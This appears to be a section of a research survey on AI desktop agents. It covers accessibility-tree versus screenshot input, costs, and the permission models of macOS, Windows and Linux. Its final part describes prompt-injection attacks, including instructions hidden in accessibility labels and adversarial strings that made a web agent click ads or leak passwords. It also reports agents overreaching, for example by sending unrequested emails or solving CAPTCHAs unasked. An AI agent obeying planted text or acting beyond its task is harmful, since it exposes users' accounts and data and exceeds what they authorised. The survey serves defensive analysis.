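*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of the effect of reading the accessibility tree, because its agents always acted through the mouse and keyboard rather than through native actions. It gave nine commercial models 275 data-science tasks on a Linux desktop, first with a screenshot at each step and then with a screenshot plus the tree.

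Eight of the nine models did better with the tree, and the median gain was 5.2 points. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose from 50.55% to 56.70%, or about 17 more tasks. GPT-5 rose from 23.63% to 29.81%. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent fell from 8.13% to 6.61%, possibly because its training had focused on screenshots and the extra text interfered. The benefit also depended on the application. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points in Jupyter, a notebook program that runs in the browser, but only 3 points in the code editor VS Code.

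The tree seems to help weaker models more. In *A11y-Compressor*, Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own hardware, on 358 OSWorld tasks. It succeeded on 7.0% of them with screenshots, 15.6% with a plain text version of the tree, and 20.7% with a compressed tree that took 22% of the tokens. These rates are generous because the model had two attempts at each task and needed only one success.

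When Takeshita and colleagues only removed redundant elements from the tree, the success rate stayed at 15.6%. It rose when they also marked which elements belonged to a dialog in front and grouped the others by function. A rival method that used a second model to pick out relevant lines also saved tokens, but scored slightly below the plain tree.

The 2024 paper that introduced OSWorld compared screenshots, the accessibility tree and both together, and the combination did well. *EntWorld* (2026) found that the combination also worked best on enterprise software, followed by the tree alone and then screenshots. It is easy to read too much into these results today because models have become much better at using images. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 71.62% on OSWorld 1.0 while working almost entirely from screenshots, though it could also run code. The old baselines measured how much the tree helped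 models that often clicked in the wrong place, so they don't show how much it helps a model that rarely does.

### Applications with good and poor trees

If the accessibility tree itself improves reliability, it should help more where applications describe their controls well. Liu and colleagues tested this on the Mac by running Codex with and without their tool, Tactile. With Tactile, the success rate rose from 45.22% to 55.26% on tasks where the important controls had useful accessibility data, and from 27.78% to 33.33% where that data was missing or unreliable.

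The gain in percentage points was nearly twice as large with good trees, but relative to each group's starting rate, the gains were almost equal, at 22% and 20%. The second group also seems to have been small. Its percentages match 10 and then 12 solved tasks out of 36, so its improvement may amount to only two more solved tasks. Liu and colleagues give no estimates of uncertainty and leave a comparison with stronger screenshot agents to future work. Tactile also provides text recognition and checks the effects of actions, both of which could help in either group.

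Liu and colleagues also tested four agent programs on 96 tasks and report gains for all of them, from 2 points for Goose to 11 for Codex. These figures are upper bounds. Each agent tried every task in three settings, one without Tactile and two with it, and the score "with Tactile" is the best of all three results, so it can't fall below the baseline. Even a useless tool would probably appear to help, because an agent that solves a task half the time by luck has a seven in eight chance of solving it at least once in three attempts.

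### What drives the cost

Most of the tokens in an agent's bill are input tokens. In the HCU runs, GPT-5.4 used more than 80 input tokens for every output token, because an agent program normally resends the conversation so far with each new call.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent looks at the invoice window ten times and the tool keeps every earlier observation in the history. The first call contains one observation, the second two and the tenth ten, so the model reads 55 observations in all. In general, *n* observations of *s* tokens each add up to *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

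The table below uses Hermes's estimate for a screenshot. For the tree, it uses Wang and colleagues' measurements of an Obsidian window in place of the invoice, once in HCU's compact format and once as raw XML. The price is $2.50 per million input tokens.

| Observation | Tokens each | Tokens over ten calls | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact tree | 1,237 | 68,035 | $0.17 |
| Screenshot | 1,500 | 82,500 | $0.21 |
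| Raw tree | 30,526 | 1,678,930 | $4.20 |

The compact tree is about 18% cheaper than the screenshot, and the raw tree is about twenty times as expensive.

The compact tree's advantage is small and can disappear. In complicated programs, the compressed trees of Takeshita and colleagues used about 3,500 tokens, more than two screenshots. A tool can also discard old images, as in tests by Shen and colleagues, where the model received the current screenshot and those from the three previous steps. The same rule would reduce the 55 screenshots in this example to 34, or 51,000 tokens, which is fewer than the compact tree uses with its full history. However, the tree would compare better if a provider counted more tokens for each image.

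The number of calls matters more than any of this, because the total number of tokens read grows roughly with its square. With five screenshots instead of ten, the model would read 22,500 tokens instead of 82,500. An interface that carries out several actions in one call and reports the changes can therefore save far more tokens than one that only shortens each observation. In the ablation, Cua Driver cost more than twice as much as HCU's tree-and-code version, though both read the tree, partly because Cua Driver needed more steps. It also returns a tree and a screenshot together by default. GPT-5.4 cost half as much with plain screenshots and code as with Cua Driver, and scored about the same.

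Caching shrinks all these differences, because a provider can store the beginning of a request and charge much less when the next request begins with the same text. The prices in the ablation apparently leave this discount out. Elsewhere in their paper, Wang and colleagues report a cost of $0.504 per task instead of $2.52 for essentially the same HCU runs and don't explain the difference. The higher prices fit a flat rate of $2.50 per million input tokens. The lower ones fit an average of about $0.36 per million, as one would expect if most of the input came from a cache. At that average rate, the tree would save about 5 cents per task on input compared with screenshots, instead of the 37 cents shown in the ablation.

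Token counts don't predict cost well. On WeaveBench, HCU used 27% more input tokens than the official setup but cost 49% less, probably because more of its input was cached.

Generating the tree can also be slow. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) measured 3 to 26 seconds on a Linux desktop, with the longest times in programs with many elements, such as LibreOffice. That test covered only one task per application, and newer tools are much faster. Liu and colleagues recorded times of 0.24 to 0.85 seconds for windows of the Mac version of Zoom, some with more than 400 elements. In the HCU ablation, the agent with the tree finished a task in 352 seconds on average, compared with 402 for the agent with screenshots.

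### The "45 times" figure

The widely repeated claim that computer use costs 45 times as much as a structured alternative comes from Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, a blog post by a company whose software generates such alternatives. Reflex tested Claude Sonnet on one task, in which it had to find a customer in a web-based admin panel, accept the customer's pending reviews and mark an order as delivered. One agent used screenshots and clicks, and the other called the application's own functions over HTTP. The first read about 551,000 tokens and the second about 12,000, a ratio of 45.

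Neither agent used an accessibility tree. An HTTP endpoint can return every pending review in one response, whereas an agent that works through the tree still has to open the right page, filter the list and press the buttons. Such an agent uses somewhat fewer tokens to read the screen but still has to take most of the steps. In the HCU ablation, the agent with the tree read 14% fewer tokens than the one with screenshots.

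The figure is unreliable even for what it does measure, because it rests on only three runs of the screenshot agent, which used from 407,000 to 751,000 input tokens, and it counts tokens without caching. The screenshot agent also failed the task at first. It accepted one of the four reviews and didn't scroll down to the others, so Reflex wrote it a 14-step walkthrough. The post itself recommends screenshot agents for software that the user can't modify, and the bookkeeper's accounting program is in that group.

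### The case for screenshots

The main argument for screenshots is that they work for any program with a window, whether or not its developer supported accessibility. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional Windows software, focuses on visual input because interface metadata is often incomplete or not detailed enough for crowded windows.

Some of the best evidence for the generality of screenshots comes from OS-Omni, a benchmark by Shen and colleagues in which agents see only screenshots. In 12 of its 300 tasks, a desktop computer shows an Android phone's screen in a window, and the agent has to work on both devices. The desktop's accessibility tree probably helps as little here as it does with a remote desktop. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 10 of these 12 tasks (83.3%), the same as the human testers, though the sample is small.

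The second argument is that vision keeps improving, so a company that builds its agent around the accessibility tree may be working around a weakness that is going away. On the Linux tasks in OS-Omni, using only screenshots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 89.6% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 85.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 95.8%. The human testers, who were seeing the tasks for the first time, succeeded 74.6% of the time.

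Progress is uneven. The best model reached 54.2% on the Mac, compared with 79.8% for people, and 66.7% on Windows, compared with 78.4%. Clicking a control next to the intended one is still among the most common errors, and the accessibility tree could prevent many of these misclicks. Shen and colleagues didn't test agents with the tree, so their results don't show how much of the gap it would close.

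Screenshots also show the agent what the user sees, including colours, icons and which window is in front. Takeshita and colleagues describe a flight-booking task in which a privacy notice covered the page. The agent with the plain tree didn't detect that the notice was blocking the page and tried to use the controls behind it. The agent with screenshots recognised the notice but clicked in the wrong place. Both failed. The agent with the compressed tree, which marked the notice as a dialog in front, dealt with it and continued. A stronger vision model might have succeeded with the screenshot alone.

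Some failures have little to do with how an agent reads the window. In OS-Omni's mock banking app, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. The benchmark counts this as one failed task, the same as if the agent had given up before sending any money.

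## What the permission lets an agent do on macOS, Windows and Linux

An agent that operates a desktop must read other programs' windows and send them input, whichever method it uses. On macOS, the user must first give the agent's program permission to do this. Windows and most Linux desktops require no such permission for the accessibility interface, so any ordinary program the user starts can read the accessibility trees of the user's other programs and press their buttons.

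### What each Mac permission covers

A permission grant is a decision, recorded by the operating system, to let a program use a protected capability. macOS manages these grants through Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains that TCC applies its rules to each app separately, and also to command-line tools and other processes.

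Before macOS 27.3, a program that asks for the Accessibility permission triggers an alert. The user can deny the request or open System Settings and grant the permission there. The permission does not expire. It normally survives restarts and updates, because macOS recognises the program by its developer's digital signature.

An agent may ask for several permissions, and their names don't make the differences obvious.

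| Permission | What it allows | Use for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Reading other programs' elements and performing native actions | Working from the tree |
| Event posting | Generating mouse and keyboard events | Clicking and typing |
| Screen Recording | Capturing other programs' windows as images | Taking screenshots |
| Input Monitoring | Reading what the user types in other programs | Usually none |
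| Automation | Sending script commands to one named application | Programs that support scripting |
| Full Disk Access | Reading protected files, such as the Messages database | Searching files; not needed for operating windows |

Event posting is a separate permission in TCC, but users don't get a separate list for it. In an Apple developer forum thread, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, one developer reports granting it through a company profile and seeing the program appear in the same list as programs with the Accessibility permission. Maccy, a clipboard manager, only needs to simulate the paste shortcut, but has to ask for a permission that covers far more.

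An agent that works from screenshots and clicks, such as Claude, needs two grants, one for Screen Recording and one for input. An agent that works only from the tree can use just one. The two share much of the same risk, since either can read an open email and press Send.

How much the Accessibility permission allows is disputed. The settings page in macOS 27.2 warns that a program with this access can read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard and record the screen (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). The developer Wojciech Kulik considers such warnings misleading. The German site ifun.de, summarising his criticism in *macOS 27.3: Apples neue Warnhinweise führen in die Irre*, points out that the permission doesn't directly open protected files, allow screen recording or capture keystrokes in protected password fields.

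Kulik is right about the permission itself, but a program that can operate other applications can also use their access. An agent without Full Disk Access can't open the Messages database, but it can open Messages and read the conversations one by one in the window. On the bookkeeper's Mac, the permission that lets the agent change a due date also lets it operate the mail client and a browser logged in to the company's bank. Apple requires permission because accessibility features could otherwise be used to get around other protections, according to its *Controlling app access to files in macOS*.

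Programs in Apple's App Sandbox, which confines an app to its own data, can't use the accessibility interface. An Apple engineer states this in the forum thread *Unable to submit my macOS window‑manager app* and advises the developer to distribute the app directly. Because Apple requires the sandbox for new apps in the Mac App Store, users generally have to get agents that read the accessibility tree from outside the store.

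The list in System Settings doesn't always show every app that has access. In *Binary executable requires Accessibility Permissions in Tahoe*, a developer reported that after an update to macOS 26.1, an app had disappeared from the list but could still use the permission.

### Why the terminal holds the grant

A command-line agent usually has no application of its own for the user to approve. When it requests a protected capability, macOS attributes the request to the application responsible for the process, normally the terminal program where the user started the agent. The request names that program, such as Terminal or a code editor with a built-in terminal, and any permission the user grants goes to it.

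Everything else the user runs from that terminal can then use the grant without a new prompt, including a script copied from a web page, a package installer or a second agent from another company. Deleting the agent doesn't remove the grant, because the terminal still has it. If the user starts the same agent from a different terminal program, macOS shows a new prompt.

Full Disk Access works the same way, and many technical users gave it to their terminal long before they used an agent. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) mentions doing this to avoid repeated permission requests. An agent started from such a terminal can read protected files without requesting access itself.

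A developer can avoid this by putting the desktop-control part of an agent into a separate, signed application that runs independently of the terminal. The user can then see that application in the list and switch it off. The application also has to check which programs send it commands, since otherwise any local program could use its permission.

### macOS 27: a new name and less power for administrators

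For years the list was called "Accessibility". In the sixth beta of macOS 27, developers found that Apple had renamed it "Device Control and Data Access". The new name better describes what a user gives an agent, but it is less helpful to someone looking for a screen reader's settings.

Apple also removed a way for company administrators to grant the Accessibility permission on a Mac without asking the employee. Administrators had relied on installing a Privacy Preferences Policy Control (PPPC) profile through mobile device management (MDM), which companies use to manage their Macs remotely. Apple deprecated this use of the profile in macOS 26.2 and removed it in macOS 27.0 (Golden Gate), according to documentation that an Apple engineer quotes in the forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*.

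The replacement is a privacy setting that administrators deliver through a newer system, declarative device management. Developers in the thread on security agents describe it as a request for consent. The employee sees a prompt with "Allow" already selected but can decline, so an employer can recommend a desktop agent to its staff but can't silently give it control of their Macs.

This also affects security software, whose makers don't want employees to be able to refuse it. One developer in the thread makes a monitoring program that runs in the background without any windows, and found no point at which macOS could show the prompt. The Apple engineer replied that the company wants users to be in control and advised developers to report the problems.

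Reports differ on how completely the betas enforced the new rule. One team found that beta 5 accepted an old profile and then ignored its Accessibility entry. Another found that an old profile worked on a freshly erased Mac running the same beta. But after the user switched the permission off and on again, the program's permission check succeeded while its calls to other programs' elements failed silently. A third developer, using a later beta, could switch the permission off and on without this fault. These reports describe unfinished software, so Apple's documentation is the better guide to the intended behaviour.

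With the fault in the second report, an agent's tool would run as if it had permission but receive nothing from any window. It might then treat every program on the Mac as having an empty tree.

### The dispute over Meta's Muse

Apple's next change followed a dispute about Muse, Meta's AI agent. Jason Aten, a technology columnist at Inc., accused Muse of reading private messages on his Mac and said he hadn't turned on Full Disk Access. According to The Straits Times' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that Muse can read messages only if the user enables both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector.

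Heer found Aten's account hard to follow. A later article by Aten suggests that he may have turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read messages afterward. The Mac developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. That is the most likely explanation, because macOS protects the Messages database from programs that don't have it. This explanation doesn't show whether Aten had also enabled the connector, which he says he had declined.

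On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. It said that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed people's files, mail and messages without those people fully understanding this, and that more autonomous agents would increase the risk. The announcement didn't name Muse, and it was about access to files rather than control of other programs. The new controls covered both when they arrived.

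### The split in macOS 27.3

The second beta of macOS 27.3, which Apple released on 16 November 2026, splits Device Control and Data Access into two settings. "Accessibility" is now for assistive technology. "System & App Protection Override" is for other programs that control applications or automate tasks, including most agents.

The two settings separate programs by purpose, and both involve reading and control. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, expected one setting to cover reading and the other to cover control, but the text on the Accessibility page still states that programs listed there can control apps as if they were the user.

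To approve an agent under the new setting, the user clicks a plus button, selects the agent and chooses one of two options:

- **Choose Apps** limits the agent to applications that the user selects.
- **Override System Protections** gives it control of the whole Mac. The user first has to confirm a series of warnings, each with its own red button. According to these warnings, the agent could read, change, delete and export all the user's data, browse websites as the user and monitor everything the user does.

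Kulik counts nine clicks for the whole procedure. Tsai found that the second option doesn't seem to include Full Disk Access, although an agent could reach some of the same data by controlling other apps.

The per-application limit is the most useful part of the change for the bookkeeper, who could allow the accounting program and the mail client but not Messages or the browser. The limit doesn't restrict what the agent does inside an allowed application, so the bookkeeper can't let the agent draft emails without also letting it send them. Allowing some applications also gives the agent much more access than allowing others. A browser may be logged in to a bank, and a terminal can run almost any command. Screen Recording is a separate permission, so an agent that also has it can presumably still see windows it isn't allowed to control.

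An agent may not know about these limits in advance. Tsai's *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026) complains that an app can't tell the system which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has allowed. If the same is true of access to applications, an agent would discover a limit only when an action failed. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that the programming interfaces aren't changing, but developers have to prepare their apps for partial access.

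Users can also set a program to ask every time it needs access. This suits an agent whose user is at the desk, but not one that runs overnight. The developer Peter Steinberger objected that he couldn't let an agent build iPhone apps unattended, even on a Mac with no data to protect.

The third addition is a blue indicator in the menu bar, which appears when one app controls another through the override. The bookkeeper might learn from it that an agent is still active after it should have finished. But window managers and similar utilities also trigger it. The commentator John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, found that it was always on and thought it would make him more likely to miss a real problem.

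According to Apple's developer note, all earlier grants remain in effect after the update, and users will see the new choices only for new requests. An agent that received full control in October would therefore keep it unless the user removes the old grant and approves the agent again with narrower access.

In the third beta of macOS 27.3, the plus button shows apps that have recently asked for access, so the user no longer has to find them on the disk. Apple had not released the final version by early December 2026. MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reported the third public beta on 1 December, and TecnoAndroid, in *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, expected the final release later that month.

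Apple also removed some hidden switches that had let testers turn off the new protections. ifun.de had described four such Terminal commands in *macOS 27.3: Entwickler kritisieren Apples neue Zugriffsabfragen*. They could disable the warnings, the per-application limits and the indicator. The published examples needed administrator rights, but an agent with a shell and the user's password could have run them.

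Heer also worries about competition, because Apple will probably exempt its own assistant, Siri, from the requests that other companies' agents have to make. Heer doesn't think Apple's motive is to protect Siri, but an agent that users can set up only after a page of red buttons is still at a disadvantage.

### Windows: integrity levels instead of prompts

Windows keeps no list of programs that may use UI Automation. An ordinary desktop program can read and operate the user's other ordinary programs for as long as it runs. It can also take screenshots and generate input. In practice, the user grants access by starting the agent. If an agent's settings let the user choose which applications it may use, the vendor, not Windows, enforces that choice.

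Windows restricts agents mainly through integrity levels, which are ranks it assigns to running programs. Most programs run at medium level, but a program started as an administrator runs at high level. User Interface Privilege Isolation stops a program from sending input to a higher-level program's windows. UI Automation is subject to a similar barrier, so an agent running at medium level can't operate the windows of a program running as an administrator.

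Such a failure can be hard to detect. According to Microsoft's documentation for SendInput, the standard Windows function for synthetic input, neither the return value nor the error code shows that this mechanism blocked the input. The agent has to look at the window again to learn that its click had no effect.

Some older business programs work only when the user runs them as an administrator. If the bookkeeper's accounting program is one of them, an agent without administrator rights can't change the due date. Running the agent as an administrator would solve this, but the agent could then also change system settings and other users' files. Finding out why the accounting program needs those rights would be safer.

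By default, Windows shows the prompt for approving administrator rights on a separate secure desktop that ordinary programs can't see or click, so an agent can't approve its own request for those rights.

Windows integrity levels do not separate programs running at the same level. An accounting program, a mail client and the agent usually all run at medium level, so the agent can operate the other two. To keep them apart, the user would need a separate account or a virtual machine.

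A screen reader has to work in administrator windows too, and Windows has an exception for this. The developer sets a flag called uiAccess in the program's manifest, a file that describes what the program needs from Windows:

```
<requestedExecutionLevel
    level="asInvoker"
    uiAccess="true" />
```

Windows honours the flag only if the program has a trusted digital signature and, under the default policy, sits in a protected folder such as Program Files. The program can then send input to the windows of programs that run with higher privileges. It still lacks administrator rights, but it can press buttons in an administrator's window, which may achieve the same result.

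Microsoft intends uiAccess for assistive technology, but Windows checks a program's signature and install location, not its purpose, so a company could make an agent that meets both conditions. Users who install an agent on Windows should find out whether it uses this flag, because the agent could then reach windows that other programs can't.

### Linux: what Wayland leaves open

AT-SPI sends its messages over its own D-Bus channel, the accessibility bus. An ordinary program running under the user's account can connect to this bus, list the applications on it, read their elements and invoke their actions. The system doesn't ask the user for permission or keep a list of approved programs. A desktop may leave accessibility switched off, but that setting applies to all programs, and a program with the user's rights can often turn it on.

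Sandboxed applications are an exception. Flatpak, a common format for Linux applications, normally filters an application's access to the accessibility bus, so the application can report its own elements to a screen reader but can't read those of other programs. An agent installed outside the sandbox isn't filtered this way.

On Linux, an agent's ability to take screenshots and generate input depends on the display system. Under the older system, X11, any program connected to the display can usually capture the screen, watch the keyboard and generate clicks. Wayland gives each program access only to its own windows and the input meant for them. An agent that needs more access has to request it from the compositor, the program that draws the desktop.

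On Linux desktops that use Wayland, an agent usually requests access to the screen, mouse and keyboard through a portal, a service that shows the user a dialog. The user can choose which screen or window to share and whether to allow control of the mouse and keyboard. Depending on what the agent requests and the desktop supports, the permission may end with the session, last while the agent is running or remain until the user revokes it.

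Wayland doesn't restrict AT-SPI, the Linux accessibility interface, because accessibility messages don't pass through the display system. An agent working from screenshots would need the user to approve a dialog before it could see or click anything, but an agent using the accessibility tree could set a date and press Send without one.

Wayland makes it harder for an agent to use the accessibility tree to work out where to click. An application under Wayland generally has no access to its window's position on the screen, so the positions in its accessibility tree may be relative to the window. The agent then has to find the window's position some other way.

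The restrictions on screenshots and input also have exceptions. Some compositors let programs capture the screen or create a virtual keyboard without going through a portal. A program with access to uinput, a Linux kernel feature for creating virtual input devices, can generate input below the level that Wayland controls. Older X11 programs running on a Wayland desktop can often still observe one another.

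### The burden on assistive technology

Rules meant to restrain agents can also obstruct screen readers and voice-control tools. Someone who can't use a mouse may need a third-party tool to get through a long series of dialogs that must be completed before that tool will work. Apple's built-in VoiceOver and Voice Control can help with the dialogs, though they may not suit everyone.

A screen reader needs to detect its own keyboard commands while the user is working in another program. Wayland blocks the method that worked under X11, so GNOME desktop developers had to create a special way for the screen reader Orca to receive these commands.

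Makers of assistive technology can apply to Apple for an entitlement, a special right granted to a developer for a particular app. New users of an app with the entitlement will see the same procedure as before macOS 27.3, and people who have already approved such an app keep their access. According to Help Net Security, apps already known to Apple also keep the old procedure for now without an entitlement, and Apple has promised further details.

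This should protect established screen readers if Apple grants the entitlements promptly, but it may not help people who depend on tools not sold as assistive technology. A clipboard manager or a program that arranges windows from the keyboard can save someone with painful hands a lot of work. Most of the complaints Tsai collected come from the makers and users of such general tools. Kulik argues that these developers can't request less access because macOS offers no narrower permission for what they do.

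Agents make the distinction even harder to draw. A blind person might use one to operate a program whose buttons have no names, which is assistive use. If Apple gave agents the entitlement, other users of the same agents would no longer see the new warnings. If it refused, disabled users would have to accept the warnings or choose a different tool. Narrower permissions, such as one for reading a window without controlling it, would reduce this conflict, but the 27.3 betas don't include any.

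### The three systems compared

The macOS column describes the 27.3 beta where it differs from earlier versions.

| | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access to the tree | The user, in System Settings | Nobody; starting the program is enough | Nobody; starting the program is enough |
| Which program has access | The approved app, or the terminal for most command-line agents | Any ordinary program in the user's session | Any program under the user's account outside a sandbox |
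| For how long | Until the user revokes it, or for one use under "ask every time" | While the program runs | While the program runs |
| What it can read and do | Read and operate all applications, or only the selected ones | Read and operate programs of equal or lower rank | Read and operate every application that reports a tree |
| Screenshots | Separate Screen Recording permission | No permission needed | Free under X11; usually a dialog under Wayland |
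| Synthetic input | Same settings list as Accessibility before 27.3 | No permission needed, but limited by rank | Free under X11; usually a dialog under Wayland |
| Provision for assistive technology | Entitlement from Apple | The uiAccess flag | AT-SPI open to all; special keyboard route for Orca on GNOME |

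## How the access leads to harm

The permissions that let an agent change a due date can also lead to harm in four ways. An outsider can plant text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. The agent can make a mistake or do something nobody asked for. Another program on the same computer can use the agent's permissions. The agent can also collect private data unrelated to its task. Working from the accessibility tree instead of screenshots makes some of these more likely and others less likely.

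### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An attacker can use prompt injection just by writing something where the agent will read it, without malware or a password. On the bookkeeper's computer, outsiders write the incoming emails, order notes, attachment names and some entries in the customer list. If the agent follows an instruction in one of these, it does so with the bookkeeper's access, and any email it sends goes out under the bookkeeper's name.

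Users can also unknowingly give the agent malicious text. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* describes attackers who share such content with someone, who then refers to it in a request. For example, a bookkeeper might ask an agent to enter the figures from an attached invoice that came from an attacker.

Seip and colleagues cite a 2026 crawl by Khodayari and colleagues that found about 15,300 injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one per 78,000. An agent opening pages at random would rarely encounter one. But an attacker targeting a particular company can email an injection to its bookkeeper instead of waiting for the company's agent to visit a page.

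The injections in Seip and colleagues' own tests look like ordinary messages. A phishing email arrives in the mail program Thunderbird from an address that imitates a Gmail one. A forum post directs the agent to the wrong code repository. In a work chat, a contact named Mike Chen replies with a malicious instruction and presents it as a prerequisite for finishing the task. The chat message may be the hardest for a model to reject, since following a colleague's advice looks like part of the job.

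Some injections contain no instructions. In another example from Seip and colleagues, a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds a package name in a forum post. An attacker could have posted the name of a malicious package instead. A filter that looks for commands would miss this, because the false name has the same form as a real one. Similarly, if the bookkeeper's agent takes a customer's new billing address from an email, it could carry out every step correctly and still send the invoice to a fraudster.

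Tree control makes no difference to injections in plain view, because the model receives the same words from a screenshot.

### Text that no one sees on the screen

An element's name doesn't have to appear on the screen. A search button may show only a magnifying glass, so its developer names it "Search" for screen readers to speak. Web developers can do this with the `aria-label` attribute, which the browser puts into the accessibility tree but doesn't draw. Images have text descriptions for the same reason, and some elements have longer help texts. Blind users need this information, so a browser can't leave it out of the tree just because it is invisible.

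An attacker can put instructions for the agent in accessibility-tree fields without the user noticing. For example, a button that looks ordinary to a bookkeeper could have an accessible name containing an instruction to forward the customer list.

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tested planted text of this kind on web pages. They used BrowserGym, a framework that turns a page's accessibility tree into text for a model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published. The planted text was a string of characters rather than a written request. An automated search altered the string until the model, on reading the page, was very likely to respond with an action the researchers had chosen.

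Seip and colleagues say these strings sit in `aria-label` attributes. Johnson and colleagues themselves describe the location more broadly, as any attacker-controlled part of a page's HTML that ends up in the tree, such as a comment, an advertisement or text in a transparent font.

For each of five real websites, including chess.com and Google Translate, Johnson and colleagues prepared one string meant to make the agent respond with a chosen action, whatever the user had asked for. They tried each string with 200 requests, and on every site the agent responded with the chosen action at least 83% of the time. The actions included clicking an advertisement, closing the tab and rejecting the user's request as cheating at chess.

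The researchers designed another string to make the agent send the user's login details to an outsider. They developed it on eight login pages and tested it on eleven others. The agent leaked both the username and the password on three of the eleven pages, and at least one of them on six. The test simulated a malicious browser extension that adds the string to any login page. Such an extension could usually read the password directly, so the result is better evidence of how readily this model leaks passwords than of how likely the attack is.

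The attack strings didn't work on two other models, Llama 2 and an early Mistral model, although Johnson and colleagues point to earlier research in which strings built for several models at once carried over to others. Finding such strings also relies on the model's internal calculations, which outsiders can't see in OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models. The attack was more likely to fail when the user's request had only one obvious next step, such as clicking a named logo. The 83% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for a current product. But any agent that reads the tree can receive hidden text this way, whichever model it uses.

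The experiments by Johnson and colleagues cover only web pages. The Thunderbird test by Seip and colleagues involves a native application, but the injection was in the visible part of an email, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would obey text hidden in a native program's labels.

Outsiders have fewer chances to plant hidden text in native programs than in web pages, because the developer writes the button names. They can still supply file names, calendar entries and image descriptions in documents. Programs built on Electron display web content in their own windows, so the findings from web pages may apply to them quite directly.

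Tree control is more vulnerable to hidden text than screenshot control, because a model that sees only the screen never receives that text. But Seip and colleagues list other attacks on screenshot agents, some that use pop-ups and some that make small changes to the image to mislead the model. An agent that reads both the tree and the screenshot, as many products do, is exposed to all of these attacks.

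Checking screenshots isn't enough to protect an agent that reads the accessibility tree. Google's developer guide to computer use describes an optional scan of screenshots for hidden instructions, but this scan would presumably miss text that exists only in the tree. A tool with access to both could flag any text in the tree that is missing from the screenshot. It would also flag the legitimate label on every icon, so it would need some way to distinguish those labels from hidden instructions.

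### Mistakes and steps nobody asked for

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it, and how much depends mostly on which control it uses. A wrong date on a draft invoice is easy to correct, but if the agent presses Send instead of Save, the customer receives an unfinished invoice.

Tree control makes some of these mistakes less likely, such as typing into the wrong window or misreading a digit. Tools like Hermes lose part of this protection because they often act through synthetic input.

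The tree makes other mistakes easier to make. A button with no name might show a dustbin icon on the screen, which would warn a model working from the image but not one using only the tree. On the Mac, the tree normally includes an application's menu commands even when the menus are closed, so a model may choose a command that the user can't see. When native actions happen in a background window, the user may notice a mistake only after the agent has finished. A mouse pointer moving towards the wrong button would give the user some warning.

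Overreach means the agent does something the user didn't request. While changing one due date, for example, it might notice three overdue invoices and email reminders to the customers. It may have found the right buttons and read every label correctly, but it misunderstood the task. The choice between the tree and screenshots therefore probably has little effect on overreach.

The tree does make overreach easier to recognise. Seip and colleagues point out that a click is harmless in itself and its effect depends on what is under the pointer. A log of coordinates might contain only a click at (486, 280), while a log of native actions would show that the agent pressed a button called Send. A tool can use the same information to decide whether to stop the agent before it acts, but only if the developer named the button accurately.

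TechRadar's November 2026 article *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac* also warns users about mistakes and advises them to think twice before giving Gemini access to family photos and other important files.

### What the 2025 benchmarks measured

Researchers have built benchmarks to measure how often agents fall for planted content or misbehave on their own. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), one of the larger benchmarks, contains 492 risky tasks that agents carry out in a virtual machine connected to the internet. In 254 tasks, the danger comes from the environment, such as a phishing email. In the other 238, it comes from the user's own request, such as an instruction to upload code to a public site without checking it for passwords or access keys.

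Each task has two measures. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the agent intended the unsafe act. A program then checks whether the agent carried it out, for example by opening the phishing site. One unsafe step makes the whole run count as unsafe. The table shows averages for ten models on the tasks where the danger came from the environment.

| Situation | Tasks | Agent intended the unsafe act | Agent completed it |
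|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 56 | 99.2% | 83.7% |
| Pop-ups and advertisements | 50 | 90.3% | 57.2% |
| Text written to induce an action | 50 | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| Account and password fraud | 33 | 84.9% | 20.5% |
| Tests that check for a human user | 33 | 74.6% | 37.5% |
| Phishing emails | 32 | 95.8% | 41.0% |

The agents overreached when they tried to solve CAPTCHAs without asking anyone for permission. These tests are meant to keep automated programs out.

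These rates are much higher than a user would see in daily work, partly because of how Yang and colleagues chose the tasks. They ran candidate tasks several times, favoured those that often led to an unsafe act, and made some tasks easier because the agents of the time were not very capable. The benchmark shows that the agents were bad at recognising danger in situations designed to test them, but it can't show how often such situations occur.

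Agents may complete fewer harmful acts than they intend because of poor skill more than caution. An agent that tried to follow the instructions in a phishing email but clicked in the wrong place counts as intending the act without completing it. A more capable agent with the same judgement would probably complete more of these acts.

Newer models were not always safer. GPT-4.1 completed the unsafe act in 14.0% of the pop-up tasks, compared with 68.8% for the older GPT-4o, but the rate rose from 53.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All ten models are now several generations old, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

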